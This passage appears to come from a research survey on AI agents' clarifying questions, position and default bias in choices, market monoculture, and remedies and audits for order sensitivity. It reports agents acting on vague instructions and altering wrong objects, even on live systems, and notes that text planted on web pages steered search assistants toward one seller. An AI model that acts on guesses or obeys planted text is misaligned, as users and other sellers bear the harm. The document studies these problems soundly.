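Web agents also ask few questions. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had simulated users describe 74 tasks in their own words, often leaving out requirements. The average share of requirements that agents met fell from 69% to 44%. The nine models could ask up to five questions per run but asked 609 in 3,330 runs, and 24% of those were about a requirement the user had omitted. Making GPT-6 Astra ask a question was not enough to recover the loss, perhaps because so many questions are not about the omitted requirements. *InteractWeb-Bench* (2026) found that agents building websites tend to treat vague instructions as complete and start work.

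*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied maintenance work on software systems, such as deleting old branches of code. Some instructions named a unique object, while the vaguest used phrases like "the old one" that fitted several. The vague version leaves the agent with a near-tie between objects, although the user has one in mind. Across five combinations of model and software, agents asked for clarification in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs.

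When the agents acted on a precise instruction, they did what the user intended and nothing more 68% of the time. With the vaguest instructions, this fell to 9%, and 75% of the actions affected a wrong object. The agents asked more often when the instruction described the object more vaguely. But they were almost as likely to act when a mistake could damage a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it could not (65.5%).

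### Does asking help?

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that it does. Its 100 programming tasks were based on freelance jobs that each paid at least $4,000, and a task counted as passed only if the software passed every test. The table shows the share of tasks passed.

| Model | No contact with the client | Questions before starting | Full requirements from the start |
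|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The agents had instructions to ask about missing details, so these figures measure how much answers help, not how often agents would ask unprompted.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, estimated the value of the questions that agents ask unprompted. They ran five models on 48 computer tasks, and success fell from 76.5% with full instructions to between 0% and 34% when part of the instructions was vague or missing. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues took each run in which an agent asked something and substituted its average result under full instructions. This raised the success rate by 3 to 24 percentage points, depending on what was unclear.

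The gains were largest when the goal was missing and smallest when restrictions, such as a rule against opening certain files, were unclear or missing. When the instructions left out the restrictions altogether, agents finished 78% of the tasks and broke a restriction in every one, but they had no hint that there was a rule to ask about.

Training can make agents ask more. The agent trained for this in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether a question was needed in 84% of all cases. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed considerably in how accurately they judged this, so a high rate alone doesn't mean that an agent asks at the right times. *Asking What Matters* (2026) adds that a useful question must be one the user can answer and must concern something that affects the result.

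### What makes agents decide anyway

A model's *harness*, the software that supplies its context and carries out its actions, affects how often it asks questions. Ji and colleagues found that Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness but in 10.5% in OpenCode. Huang and colleagues report average rates of 8.5% to 10.7% under three harnesses and 26.6% under a fourth. The cause of these differences is unclear. Ji and colleagues conjecture that agents ask more when the harness gives them a specific tool for asking questions. Such a tool can't be sufficient, because the agents in *iPrefBench* and *PersonaCUABench* had one and still asked few questions.

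Some interfaces give an agent no way to express uncertainty. Suppose two hotels tie for third place in a traveller's ranking, and a form asks whether one of them is in her top three. Hosseini and colleagues asked models questions like this and allowed "yes", "no" or "uncertain". GPT-5.2 answered "uncertain" 63% of the time, Claude 40%, GPT-OSS 120B 30% and Gemini never. They then asked for the list of top items first and allowed only "yes" or "no", and every model said "yes" at least 90% of the time. Asking for the list may have contributed, but a website that stored only the final answer would record a clear judgement even though GPT-5.2 had mostly answered "uncertain" when it could. Similarly, a model that always answers "A" may have no other way to show indifference.

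Scoring agents by completed tasks penalizes them for asking. *AM-Bench* counts a task as incomplete if the agent stops to wait for a necessary answer. In one *PersonaCUABench* task, an older user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer. The agent stopped as she wished and she gave it top marks, but the automatic checker recorded a failure. Such stops made up 11.2% of the cases that lost points.

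The same kind of scoring can reward a lucky guess. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviewed successful runs on tasks with ambiguous requests to check whether the agent had identified the item the user meant before selecting it. In 20 of 23 successes by a model called Terra, the model apparently had not. Ji and colleagues argue, but did not test, that rewarding completion during training makes models act when they should ask. This is plausible, since *CLEAT* shows that training can change whether models ask.

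Deployers also have a reason to let agents proceed without checking. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests, and that it built a more automatic mode because users were tired of being asked. That is evidence of pressure to interrupt people less, although approving an action is easier than explaining what one wants. We can still only guess how much an instruction to carry on without asking reduces useful questions, since Ji and colleagues switched off confirmation for every agent and so had no comparison.

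An agent that is willing to ask may have nobody to answer it during a long unattended run. *SWE-Clar* makes agents ask all their questions before they start, because a real client may not be available throughout a project. In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, about 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange. If one of the later questions comes up while nobody is available, the agent can stop until someone is, or let something like framing, position or a default settle the choice.

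## When does an arbitrary choice have real consequences?

There is a good case that letting position or a default settle a choice does no harm. If two rooms are equally good for a traveller, the method of picking between them can't leave her better or worse off. An agent that always books the first room on the list serves her as well on every trip as one that deliberates for an hour, and it costs less to run.

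This reasoning is sound for one user making one choice between equal options. It assumes that nobody else cares which option the agent picks, that other agents pick independently, that nobody can exploit the agent's habit, that no later choice builds on this one, and that the options are in fact equal.

### Equal for the buyer, unequal for the sellers

Suppose two sellers offer the same kettle at the same price, and agents buy a million of them, choosing the first-listed kettle 65% of the time. That is about GPT-4o's rate when little else separated two products. If the shop always lists the same seller first, that seller makes 650,000 sales and the other makes 350,000. At a profit of $5 per kettle, the first seller earns $1.5 million more, although no buyer is worse off.

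If the shop lists each seller first half the time, each seller makes 500,000 sales. The agents are as biased as before, so the gap in sales comes from the bias and the fixed order together.

Whether the second seller has a complaint is less clear. A shopper who always uses the nearer of two bakeries wrongs nobody. But the philosopher John Broome holds that when people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, fairness requires giving them equal chances. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) gives this argument little weight in hiring, because applicants differ in merit and so have unequal claims. That reply doesn't work for a tie, where the merits are equal by assumption. The kettle seller's complaint is still weak, since a seller has little claim to any particular sale. If an agent always chose the first of two equally good job applicants, the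 second applicant would have a stronger complaint.

### Copies of one model pick alike

Arbitrary choices tend to even out when they are made independently. If a million shoppers each tossed a fair coin to choose between two sellers, each seller's total would almost certainly be within 2,000 of 500,000. Copies of one model share a tie-break rule, so they tend to favor the same seller, and the gap widens as they make more purchases.

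Buyers can lose too when the popular option has limited capacity. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents hire trucks from 20 simulated carriers every day for 30 days. The agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models and had different priorities, such as cost or reliability. On the first day, up to 38 of the 50 made the same carrier their first choice, which was more than it could serve. Models from all three companies favoured that carrier. In the main GPT condition, the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 over the month, and the shippers' surplus (what a delivery is worth to them minus its price) halved. Showing the agents how much capacity each carrier had left raised average surplus from 0.19 to 0.41, which suggests that crowding caused much of the loss.

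In the market that Ezaki and colleagues describe most closely, the favourite was the cheapest of the highly reliable carriers, so the choice was not arbitrary. Keeping the list in a fixed order instead of shuffling it had no clear effect on how concentrated the choices were, so position seems to have mattered little once prices and ratings differed. The agents favoured the same carrier because they had similar reasons, but a shared tie-break rule could produce the same concentration even among agents with no reason to prefer one option.

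*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that it can lower the quality of decisions even when the shared algorithm is better than what it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest remaining applicant on its ranking.

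Let U(A) be the expected quality of the first firm's hire when it uses the algorithm, and U(H) the expected quality when it uses a human. Let U(AH) be the expected quality of the second firm's hire when the first firm used the algorithm and the second used a human, and so on for the other pairs.

1. If both firms use the algorithm, the second gets the algorithm's runner-up. An equally accurate human would do better on average, because a fresh ranking supplies a new first choice whenever the two rankings disagree about the best applicant.
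2. Now make the algorithm more accurate until this advantage just disappears. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm then does equally well either way: U(A) + U(AA) = U(H) + U(AH).
3. A firm that hires second would rather follow a less accurate rival, which more often leaves the best applicant behind. So U(HH) is greater than U(AH).
4. It follows that total quality with two algorithms, U(A) + U(AA), is lower than with two humans, U(H) + U(HH).
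5. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate still, each firm does better by using it whatever the other does, but the total remains lower than with two humans.

The theorem assumes the effects in steps 1 and 3. It also requires that applicants differ in quality, because the loss comes from firms sharing a mistake about who is best. If applicants are exactly equal, total quality is the same whoever gets the jobs. The theorem therefore applies to ties only when applicants who appear tied actually differ in quality.

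Later work suggests that the loss is limited. Hedden and Raghavan cite a bound from a more general model in which firms choose freely between shared and independent rankings. The best achievable total is at most twice what the firms reach when each pursues its own interest, and the gap is usually much smaller. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models.

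Applicants still care who gets the jobs. In a 2022 article that Hedden and Raghavan answer, Creel and Hellman warn of "algorithmic leviathans", single systems that make decisions across a whole sector. One employer's arbitrary rule keeps an applicant out of one job, but the same rule at every employer can shut her out of work. Creel and Hellman argue that the exclusion is wrong because of its scale, and that arbitrariness makes it worse only because an arbitrary rule has no benefit to offset the harm.

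Hedden and Raghavan reply that monoculture changes who misses out but not how many people do. With 100 applicants and 90 jobs, ten people miss out whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. If the firms share one algorithm, the second-ranked applicant moves to the top of the list for the next firm once the first has been hired.

This reply works because each applicant can fill only one job. A seller with plenty of stock can serve every buyer, and a software library can serve every project, so the agents never have to turn to the runner-up. The worry about exclusion is therefore stronger for products than for jobs.

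Sharing an arbitrary rule can even help. Some school systems break ties for places by ranking pupils at random. Hedden and Raghavan report that more pupils get into one of their top choices when every school uses the same random ranking than when each school draws its own. Unlike "take the first one listed", though, a random draw gives every pupil the same chance beforehand. One shared model could also randomise its picks, so unequal chances are a problem with fixed tie-break rules more than with monoculture.

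Hedden and Raghavan find an objection about learning more persuasive. If two new restaurants look equally good and every agent books the first one listed, nobody finds out whether the other is better. In the freight market, crowding partly solved this problem, because full trucks and rising prices pushed agents towards carriers with few or no reviews. One such carrier was excellent but had a poor score from four early reviews. It served 81 loads, and its displayed rating rose from 0.25 to 0.84. A software library has no capacity limit, so crowding would not push agents towards its untried rivals.

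Using several models may not restore independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that different models make the same mistakes, especially larger models and those from the same company. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), models' choices were more alike than people's even when nothing rewarded agreement, and people did far better than models when they were rewarded for choosing differently. Mixing the three companies' models also had no clear effect on concentration in the freight market.

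The size of such effects is disputable. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement can nearly disappear, depending on how much agreement the analyst expects from independent models and which models and questions the analyst includes. Exact ties avoid part of this problem because independent, unbiased picks between two identical products would split evenly.

### A tie-break rule that someone can buy

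In the kettle example, a seller gains $1.5 million by being listed first instead of second, so the shop can charge nearly that much for first place. Buyers lose nothing while the kettles are equal. But if the shop sells first place, the maker of a slightly worse kettle may buy it, and the agents' habit of picking the first option then affects choices between unequal kettles.

In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulated a market of this kind with six sellers, one platform and one shopping agent. The platform could rank products by quality, by sellers' bids, or by a mixture of the two. Sellers could bid and write descriptions designed to appeal to the agent. The platform and the sellers learned by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, without communicating, and Affonso averaged the results over 100 runs.

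Consumer surplus, measured as the quality of the chosen product minus its price, averaged 0.303 when the platform ranked by quality and the sellers did nothing. It fell by 27.0% when only the platform learned. When only the sellers learned, it rose by 9.6%, because better products had higher profit margins and their sellers could afford more persuasive descriptions. When both learned, it fell by 37.1%, which is 19.7 percentage points worse than the sum of the separate effects. Affonso calls this *vertical tacit collusion*, meaning that a platform and its sellers exploit the same weakness without any agreement.

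No language model took part. The agent was a formula that scored each product as 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price, plus bonuses, and then chose by softmax. These were the main assumptions:

| Feature | Assumed effect on the score |
|---|---|
| First place in the ranking | +1.30 |
| Second or third place | +0.90 |
| Endorsement badge | +1.20 |
| Each of three levels of persuasive description | up to +0.50 |
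| Best product instead of worst, at the assumed prices | about +0.05 |

The last row follows from the weights and the sellers' prices. This agent gives quality very little weight, so almost every choice is a near-tie for the agent, though not for the buyer, who gains 0.53 more from the best product than from the worst. Affonso justifies the weights by citing Allouah and colleagues' finding that Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half of the page 77% of the time. That share implies a position bonus of about 1.2, but it doesn't show how much weight a real agent gives quality. For the price-sensitive models in the headphone experiments, a price difference of about 3% would outweigh the advantage of being listed first.

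The 37.1% fall in what buyers get, from 0.303 to 0.191, mostly measures what they lose when a platform stops ranking by quality. In the fair market, the platform puts the best product first, so the agent's biases help buyers. The agent gives quality so little weight that, without those biases, it would choose almost at random. Buyers would then get about 0.14 on average, less than the 0.191 they get when the platform and sellers both exploit the biased agent.

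Affonso found that, with the ranking rule fixed, the sellers' efforts helped buyers slightly as long as bids had no more than two thirds of the weight, and hurt them badly when only bids counted. Position bias alone accounted for a 29.4% fall in surplus. Replacing the agent with one that judged only quality and price reduced the extra harm of both sides learning together from 19.7 points to 0.7. Keeping the biases but tripling the weight on quality reduced that harm to 10.6 points.

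Experiments with real models show that sellers can influence agents, but they don't show that a whole market would develop this way. Allouah and colleagues had an AI system rewrite product descriptions using data on competitors' sales. A single rewrite significantly raised the product's market share in 25% of experiments, and the average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping model.

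Buecheler and colleagues cite research in which text planted on web pages made publicly released search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit its competitors'. Each seller gains by planting text whatever the others do, but if many do it, the assistants recommend all of their products less often.

### Losing money through a series of swaps

Incomparable options create a different problem, even when one agent serves one user. The small-improvement test has three options: the courtyard room at 109 euros (A+), the same room at 110 euros (A), and the river room (B), which the traveller finds incomparable with both.

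1. The agent has booked A+, and the site offers to exchange it for B. Neither is better, so the agent may take either, and it takes B.
2. The site offers to exchange B for A. Again neither is better, and the agent takes A.
3. The traveller now has the courtyard room for 110 euros instead of 109.

Each swap was permissible, but together they cost her a euro. The site could repeat the trick at 111 euros and then 112, until the courtyard room became so expensive that she clearly preferred the river room. If she had been indifferent between A+ and B, meaning she found them exactly as good as each other, B would have been better than A, and the agent would have refused the second swap.

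Philosophers call such a sequence a *money pump*. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers it with the rule that an agent should never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The traveller has given up A+, so she must refuse A, which is worse than A+, and keep B. This goes against none of her preferences, since she does not prefer A to B. The essay argues that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and it can predict its own later choices.

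The philosopher Johan Gustafsson objects that A+ is no longer available at the second swap. The agent is then choosing between B and A, neither is better, and its earlier options give it no reason to rule out A. This is a serious objection to the rule as an account of rational choice. It matters less to a designer, who wants to save the traveller a euro and can have the agent record what it turned down.

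The requirement to know the trades in advance is a bigger problem in practice. If the river hotel cancels unexpectedly and the only rooms left are A and something worse, the rule forbids both because both are worse than A+, which leaves the traveller without a room. A usable version needs an exception for cases where every remaining option is worse than one the agent gave up. Any other copy of the agent that handles the second offer must also have access to the record.

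Some evidence suggests that models' judgements are inconsistent enough to cause such losses. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items, and how much money would make her indifferent to exchanging one for another. The two kinds of answer should match. If she would pay 120 euros for the river room and 112 for the courtyard room, she should pay 8 euros to switch from the courtyard to the river. Ford and colleagues found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers. An agent that estimated the switch at 15 euros could agree to pay 12 for it, although its own estimates of the two rooms make it worth only 8. The study measured judgements, however, so it doesn't show how often agents make losing trades.

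### Ties that are not really ties

A false tie does little harm when the agent has judged the options nearly correctly. On $100 products, GPT-4.1's 9% failure rate at a 1% discount would waste an average of 9 cents per purchase. An individual buyer wouldn't notice that, but it would add up to $90,000 over a million purchases. A position effect that overrides a fragile preference also does little harm in a single choice, but the losses can add up over many.

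The user can lose much more when the agent gives the options similar scores only because it lacks information, as with the traveller who hasn't mentioned that she sleeps badly.

When many agents share a habit, they make such mistakes together. Suppose a thousand light sleepers use copies of the same agent, and none has mentioned street noise. If the agents picked at random, about 500 users would get the quiet courtyard. If the agents all book the first room listed, either all thousand users get the courtyard or none do. The average over the two possible layouts is still 500, but the hotel site's choice of layout now affects a thousand people at once.

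### When it is safe to let position decide

An arbitrary choice is harmless when the stakes are low, the user can reverse it, other agents aren't choosing by the same habit, and nobody else loses by it. Taking one of several identical cans from a shelf and naming a temporary file both meet all four conditions.

These conditions guard against different harms, so meeting one doesn't make up for missing another. Low stakes and easy reversal limit the damage when options only seemed equal, as when a traveller who can't sleep can change rooms. But they don't help a seller whom the shop always lists second. Choices can also be trivial individually without being independent. In the shared-resource game, for example, agents that all kept a default of 26 tokens would have made the group lose money.

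Most of the evidence for these harms comes from tests and models:

| Harm | Where it has appeared |
|---|---|
| Page content steers agents towards one seller | Production search assistants; real models in a mock shop |
| A favoured position wins extra sales | Real models in mock shops |
| An agent misses a slightly better offer | Real models in a mock shop |
| Agents crowd onto one supplier | Real models in a simulated market |
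| A platform and its sellers exploit position bias | Simulation with a formula in place of the agent |
| A shared ranking lowers total quality | Mathematical model |
| Swaps between incomparable options lose money | Philosophical argument |

The coding agent Claude Code is a released product, so its repeated choice of the same payment and testing services could already be diverting business from equally good rivals. But Amplifying recorded those choices in its own test projects and did not measure whether the rivals lost sales.

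## What reduces the pull of position and wording?

A deployer has good reason to weaken the effect of position if shops can sell the first position or if many agents favor the same one. A successful remedy lets an agent's weak preference decide, but if two options are exactly tied, the agent has no preference to recover and a remedy can at most make the tie visible.

### Instructions to ignore position

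The cheapest remedy is a sentence in the prompt. Allouah and colleagues told the agents in their mock shop not to be influenced by a product's position. In another version, they also said that the user was price-sensitive. Their estimates imply how much more a product in the top row could cost and still appeal to the agent as much as the same product in the bottom row:

| Model | Standard prompt | Told to ignore position | Also told the user is price-sensitive |
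|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 105% | 80% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97% | 75% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 23% | −3% (slightly favours the bottom row) |

Telling the agents to ignore position left most of the effect in place. It weakened Gemini's preference for the top row but strengthened the one for the third column. Mentioning the user's budget helped far more, mainly because it made the agents so sensitive to price that a small price difference could outweigh the advantage of the top row. But when two identical products in the same column cost the same, Claude Sonnet 4 would still take the upper one about 65% of the time, down from 78% under the standard prompt.

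### More reasoning

In the basket game, Cherep and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting didn't reliably help, and that newer reasoning models helped inconsistently and were expensive. In the grocery shop, reasoning weakened the pull of defaults mainly in two of the larger models, so a deployer can't count on more reasoning to make a small, cheap model less susceptible to them.

Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning redirects a page's influence instead of removing it. Agents that reasoned kept fewer of the preselected groceries but bought products labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction more often (98%, up from 96%). The conclusion may be too pessimistic, since a satisfaction rating, if true, gives a shopper with no stated preference some reason to buy.

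### Asking in every order

With two rooms, trying every order takes two requests. If the agent picks the courtyard room both times, its preference is strong enough to overcome position, and it can book that room. If it picks whichever room comes first, each room is picked once. The model is as biased as before, but the deployer's software can now detect the tie. With a single request, the agent would have booked the first room with no sign that position had decided the choice.

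If the model's probabilities are available, the software can average their logarithms across the two orders, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. The position bonus cancels out if it is the same size in both orders. In the earlier example, where the model prefers the river room by 0.2 logits and gives the first-listed room a bonus of 7, this method gives the river room 55%, whereas averaging the probabilities themselves hid the preference almost completely.

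The number of possible orders grows quickly, from 6 for three options to 24 for four and 40,320 for eight. A common shortcut is to use only the rotations of the list, such as ABC, BCA and CAB. This takes one request per option and puts each option in each position once. But B still comes directly after A in two of the three lists, so rotations don't cancel effects that depend on an option's neighbours.

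Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, compared several remedies on *decision models*, which, like Jev, return a probability for each option instead of writing text. An agent can use one to pick its next tool or click. The researchers trained a small decision model and measured its accuracy first as an average over different orders of the options, then by counting only the questions it got right in every order tested. The second figure was 10.4 percentage points lower. Averaging the model's answers over two random orders cut this gap to 7.0 points, over four to 5.0, and over eight to 3.5.

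Longer lists need to be tried in more orders. With eight orders, the gap was 0.1 points for four options but 2.8 points for sixty. On questions with 151 options, trying every rotation took 4.8 seconds, compared with about 0.04 seconds for a single request.

A method that takes less compute is to estimate the model's overall preference for each position and subtract it from every answer. Liu and colleagues tried two versions, but neither helped, and one widened the gap to 12.5 points. Subtraction would work if the model favored each position by the same amount on every question, so that amount must depend largely on the question.

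Small errors also add up when an agent makes several choices in a row. Liu and colleagues tested ten existing decision models on web tasks. Under the worst order, the most robust of them kept 89% of its average success rate at the first step but only 54% by the fifth.

### Sampling for a hidden preference

Yin and colleagues warn that randomising the order only randomises which option benefits, and that averaging can give both options equal scores when the bias is strong. They recommend asking many times in both orders at a higher temperature, which can reveal a preference that is hidden at temperature 0.

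Detecting a weak preference this way takes many answers. By a standard sample-size calculation, distinguishing the 62.5% share in the worked example from an even split takes roughly 120 answers, and detecting a 56% share, the largest found for GPT-4o-mini's colour choices, takes more than 500. That is hard to justify for one hotel booking, because a preference this weak means the model treats the rooms as nearly equal. It makes more sense for a choice the agent will repeat thousands of times, such as which supplier to use.

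Yin and colleagues also suggest using the bias as a signal. Since the models they tested tended to take the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones, a strong pull towards the second could trigger a human review. The quality level at which the preference switched differed between models, so a deployer would have to measure it for each one.

### Judging each option alone first

A model that sees only one option can't favour its place in a list. Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, use this in a method called Runoff:

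1. Show the model one option at a time and ask whether it is the correct answer. The option's score is the log-probability of "yes" minus the log-probability of "no".
2. Convert the scores into shares that add up to one.
3. Keep the smallest group of top options that holds at least 99% of the total, with a minimum of three.
4. Rank these options by score and show the model every rotation of that ranking.
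5. Average the log-probabilities across the rotations and choose the option with the highest result.

The calculation doesn't use the list's original order. If four of twenty options survive the first round, the model reads 20 + 4² = 36 option descriptions, compared with 20² = 400 if it reads every rotation of the full list.

Huang and colleagues tested Runoff with Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 (12B) on five sets of questions with between 3 and 20 options:

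| Method | Average accuracy | Answers changed by shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| One list | 68.3% | 18.6% |
| Every rotation of the full list | 70.3% | 9.3% |
| Runoff | 69.0% | 0% |

Most of Runoff's accuracy loss came from hard reasoning questions, where the first round discarded the correct answer more often. The second round is necessary because choosing by the individual scores alone gave only 63.3% accuracy. A few flips remain because some commercial models can give different answers to identical requests. For Jev, Runoff cut the flip rate from 5.3% to 0.9%.

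Flips were most common when the model was least certain. With 20 options, shuffling changed more than a third of Qwen's answers when its top option had less than 80% of the total in step 2, but only 7% when it had at least 99.9%. Yet when Qwen saw the full list, the average probability it gave its answer differed little between the two groups, at 93% and 99.5%. A high probability from a single list is therefore poor evidence that position didn't decide the answer.

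Confidence averaged over several orders may be a better guide. *Maya a1* (Khan and Logesh L, 2026) studied Laya, a small decision model. Reordering changed its answers on 54% of the questions in the third where it was least confident, and on 8% in the third where it was most confident.

Huang and colleagues also found that the order of options with almost no chance of being chosen can affect the choice. Rearranging only the options outside Qwen's top three changed 15.3% of its answers, about as many as rearranging only the top three (14.0%). This helps explain why subtracting a fixed bonus for each position doesn't work.

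When Runoff made the choices for an agent that operates a computer, the agent solved 27 of 316 tasks instead of 21 with one model, and 14 instead of 9 with another. The gains could be partly luck, because each version ran only once.

All of these questions had correct answers. For hotel rooms, the first-round question would have to be something like "Would this room suit the user?", and the model might answer yes for both rooms with equal confidence. The proof that order doesn't affect Runoff's result also assumes that no two options get exactly the same score, so something else would have to determine the ranking of several identical rooms.

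### Changing what the agent sees

A deployer can shuffle a list before the model reads it, which would balance the two kettle sellers' sales even if the website always uses the same order. But shuffling doesn't make the agent any better at acting on a weak preference, and it discards useful information if the site puts the most relevant results first.

Removing pre-filled values eliminates their influence, but it also removes any useful information they contained, such as a guest count that someone entered for a reason.

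Softer wording can also weaken useful defaults. Montero-Porras and colleagues found that inviting the model to "select whatever number you prefer" reduced the pull of all six defaults in the extraction game, including the one best for the group. A deployer who wants agents to keep a sensible spending limit should therefore avoid inviting them to choose freely.

The effect also varies between models. When the default was 18 tokens, replacing the "pre-selected" sentence with this invitation lowered the probability of answering 18 from 0.99 to 0.00 in Llama 3.3 but raised it from 0.73 to 0.96 in GPT-5.4 nano.

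### Training a model to ignore order

The simplest training method is to shuffle the options each time a model sees an example. Khan and Logesh L trained Laya further on 2,818 examples written by another language model. Before this training, reordering the options changed Laya's answers to 25.8% of the test questions. Training with shuffled options cut this to 7.2%, while training on the same examples without shuffling cut it to 11.4%, so most of the improvement came from practice on similar questions. When they repeated the training from different random starting points, the averages were 8.5% with shuffling and 11.3% without, so the benefit of shuffling may be even smaller.

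Shuffling the options during training made answers more stable when the options differed, but it didn't remove the preference for certain positions when the options were identical. Khan and Logesh L gave the models 12 options with the same description and divided the probability of the most favoured position by that of the least favoured. The ratio was 4.9 for the original Laya, 2.2 after training with shuffling and 1.4 after training without it.

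Changing how the model reads the list worked much better. In *tree attention*, each option can draw on the question and on its own earlier words, but not on the other options. Every option also starts from the same position number, so the model can't tell which came first. The table shows how this compared with shuffling in the experiments by Liu and colleagues:

| Version of the model | Average accuracy, all seven datasets | Average accuracy, three unfamiliar datasets | Accuracy lost in the worst order, all seven datasets (points) |
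|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.9% | 59.5% | 10.4 |
| Options reshuffled, two rounds of training | 68.6% | 58.7% | 9.8 |
| Options reshuffled, four rounds of training | 67.7% | 57.1% | 9.5 |
| Tree attention added without retraining | 66.8% | 58.6% | 0 |
| Tree attention used in training | 67.9% | 59.0% | 0 |

Shuffling helped less here than it did for Laya, perhaps because the baseline's training examples already had correct answers spread evenly across the list. Tree attention removed the effect of order with almost no loss of accuracy, but made each training step take about 20% longer. Khan and Logesh L trained Laya with a similar design and got a flip rate of 0.5%.

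Tree attention requires access to the model's internals, so a deployer who rents a model through a commercial service can't add it. The experiments used small decision models given tidy lists, so they don't show how well the design would work for a general agent reading a web page.

Training can also reward consistency. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to do this. The model answers the same question with the options and labels rearranged, and its reward depends partly on whether its choices agree. Without such a reward, a model can do well in one order and badly in another without being penalized.

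Rewarding consistency could hide an exact tie, because a model could earn the reward by always choosing the more familiar hotel name instead of reporting the tie. Removing one arbitrary influence can also leave others in place. Laya still preferred certain option names after the design change had almost eliminated its preference for certain positions.

Even a model whose scores don't depend on order can end up choosing by position. If it gives two identical rooms the same score, software that selects the highest score may return the first room listed, as many standard functions do.

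### An audit for deployers

Since these remedies work unevenly across models and tasks, a deployer needs to test the finished agent with the prompts, tools, temperature and reasoning setting that it will use in practice. A useful audit would include these steps:

1. *Collect realistic choices and add matched ones.* Some pairs should be identical except for their names. In others, one option should be slightly better, for example 1%, 3% or 10% cheaper.
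2. *Repeat some requests without changing anything.* This shows how often the agent's answers vary by chance.
3. *Change the order.* Use every rotation for short lists and several random orders for long ones. Simply reversing a list of three leaves the middle option where it was, and Yin and colleagues found one set of colours for which GPT-4o-mini always picked the middle option at a temperature of 0.
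4. *Change the labels separately*, so that a preference for "A" doesn't look like a preference for first place.
5. *Change the wording.* Use several versions of each request. For forms, compare an empty field with different pre-filled values, each introduced in more than one way.
6. *Report the results by how close the options were.* An average over easy and difficult choices can hide a large effect in near-ties.

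Testing two orders is not enough to detect unstable answers reliably when lists are longer. Of the questions on which Laya's answer changed in at least one of the orders tested, two random orders were enough to detect the change in 77% with three options, 56% with five and 48% with twelve. Four orders were enough in 92% with five options and 82% with twelve.

The main result should be how often position alone decides the choice. Suppose an agent sees 200 pairs of rooms, each in both orders. It books the same room both times in 150 pairs, the first-listed room both times in 42, and the second-listed room both times in 8. Its choice followed position in 50 pairs, or 25%, but some of these could be chance, since an agent that tossed a coin for every booking would pick the same position both times in half of all pairs. Chance should favor each position about equally, so the difference of 34 pairs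 suggests that a preference for the first-listed room decided the choice in at least 17% of pairs.

The report should say how good the agent's choices were as well as how consistent they were, for example by giving how often it took the cheaper of two otherwise identical products. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) found that a model can become less sensitive to order without becoming more accurate.

Many deployers can afford an audit of this kind. Testing 100 choices between three options, with three rotations, four wordings and three repeats, takes 3,600 runs. But one audit isn't enough, because a model can change while its name stays the same. Allouah and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's bonus for the top row rose from 0.34 to 0.66 logits between early August and late September 2025, with the same prompt both times.

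## What should settle the choice when the agent's values do not?

An agent could pass an order audit and still have to choose between two rooms that are equally good for the traveller. Removing the effect of position leaves a tie, and the deployer can decide how to break it but needs some rule for doing so. Two papers from May 2026 examine the unavoidable trade-offs in any such rule.

### Why no rule can have every virtue

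Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, proved that a rule can't be deterministic and anonymous and also break every tie. A *deterministic* rule gives the same result whenever it receives the same information. An *anonymous* rule ignores what the options are called, so if two options swap names, they also swap places in the ranking. The proof needs only one case in which the options are interchangeable, such as two identical cans:

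1. Suppose the rule ranks can 1 above can 2.
2. Swap the names. The information is exactly what it was before, so a deterministic rule must again put can 1 on top.
3. An anonymous rule must now put can 2 on top, because the names have moved.
4. No rule can do both.

The argument also applies to longer cycles. Suppose three football teams are level on points. The first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first, all by the same margin, and their other results are the same. A rule that ranks the first team above the second must also rank the second above the third and the third above the first, which is impossible.

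Feys lists four ways to handle ties. A rule can leave some unbroken, favour particular names, draw at random, or use outside information, such as a pre-tournament seeding.

The theorem is sound, but it applies only when the available information can't tell the options apart. A courtyard room and a river room do differ, so "take the courtyard" is a deterministic, anonymous rule that breaks the tie. But the user has given no reason to favour courtyards, and the theorem doesn't address whether a rule needs one.

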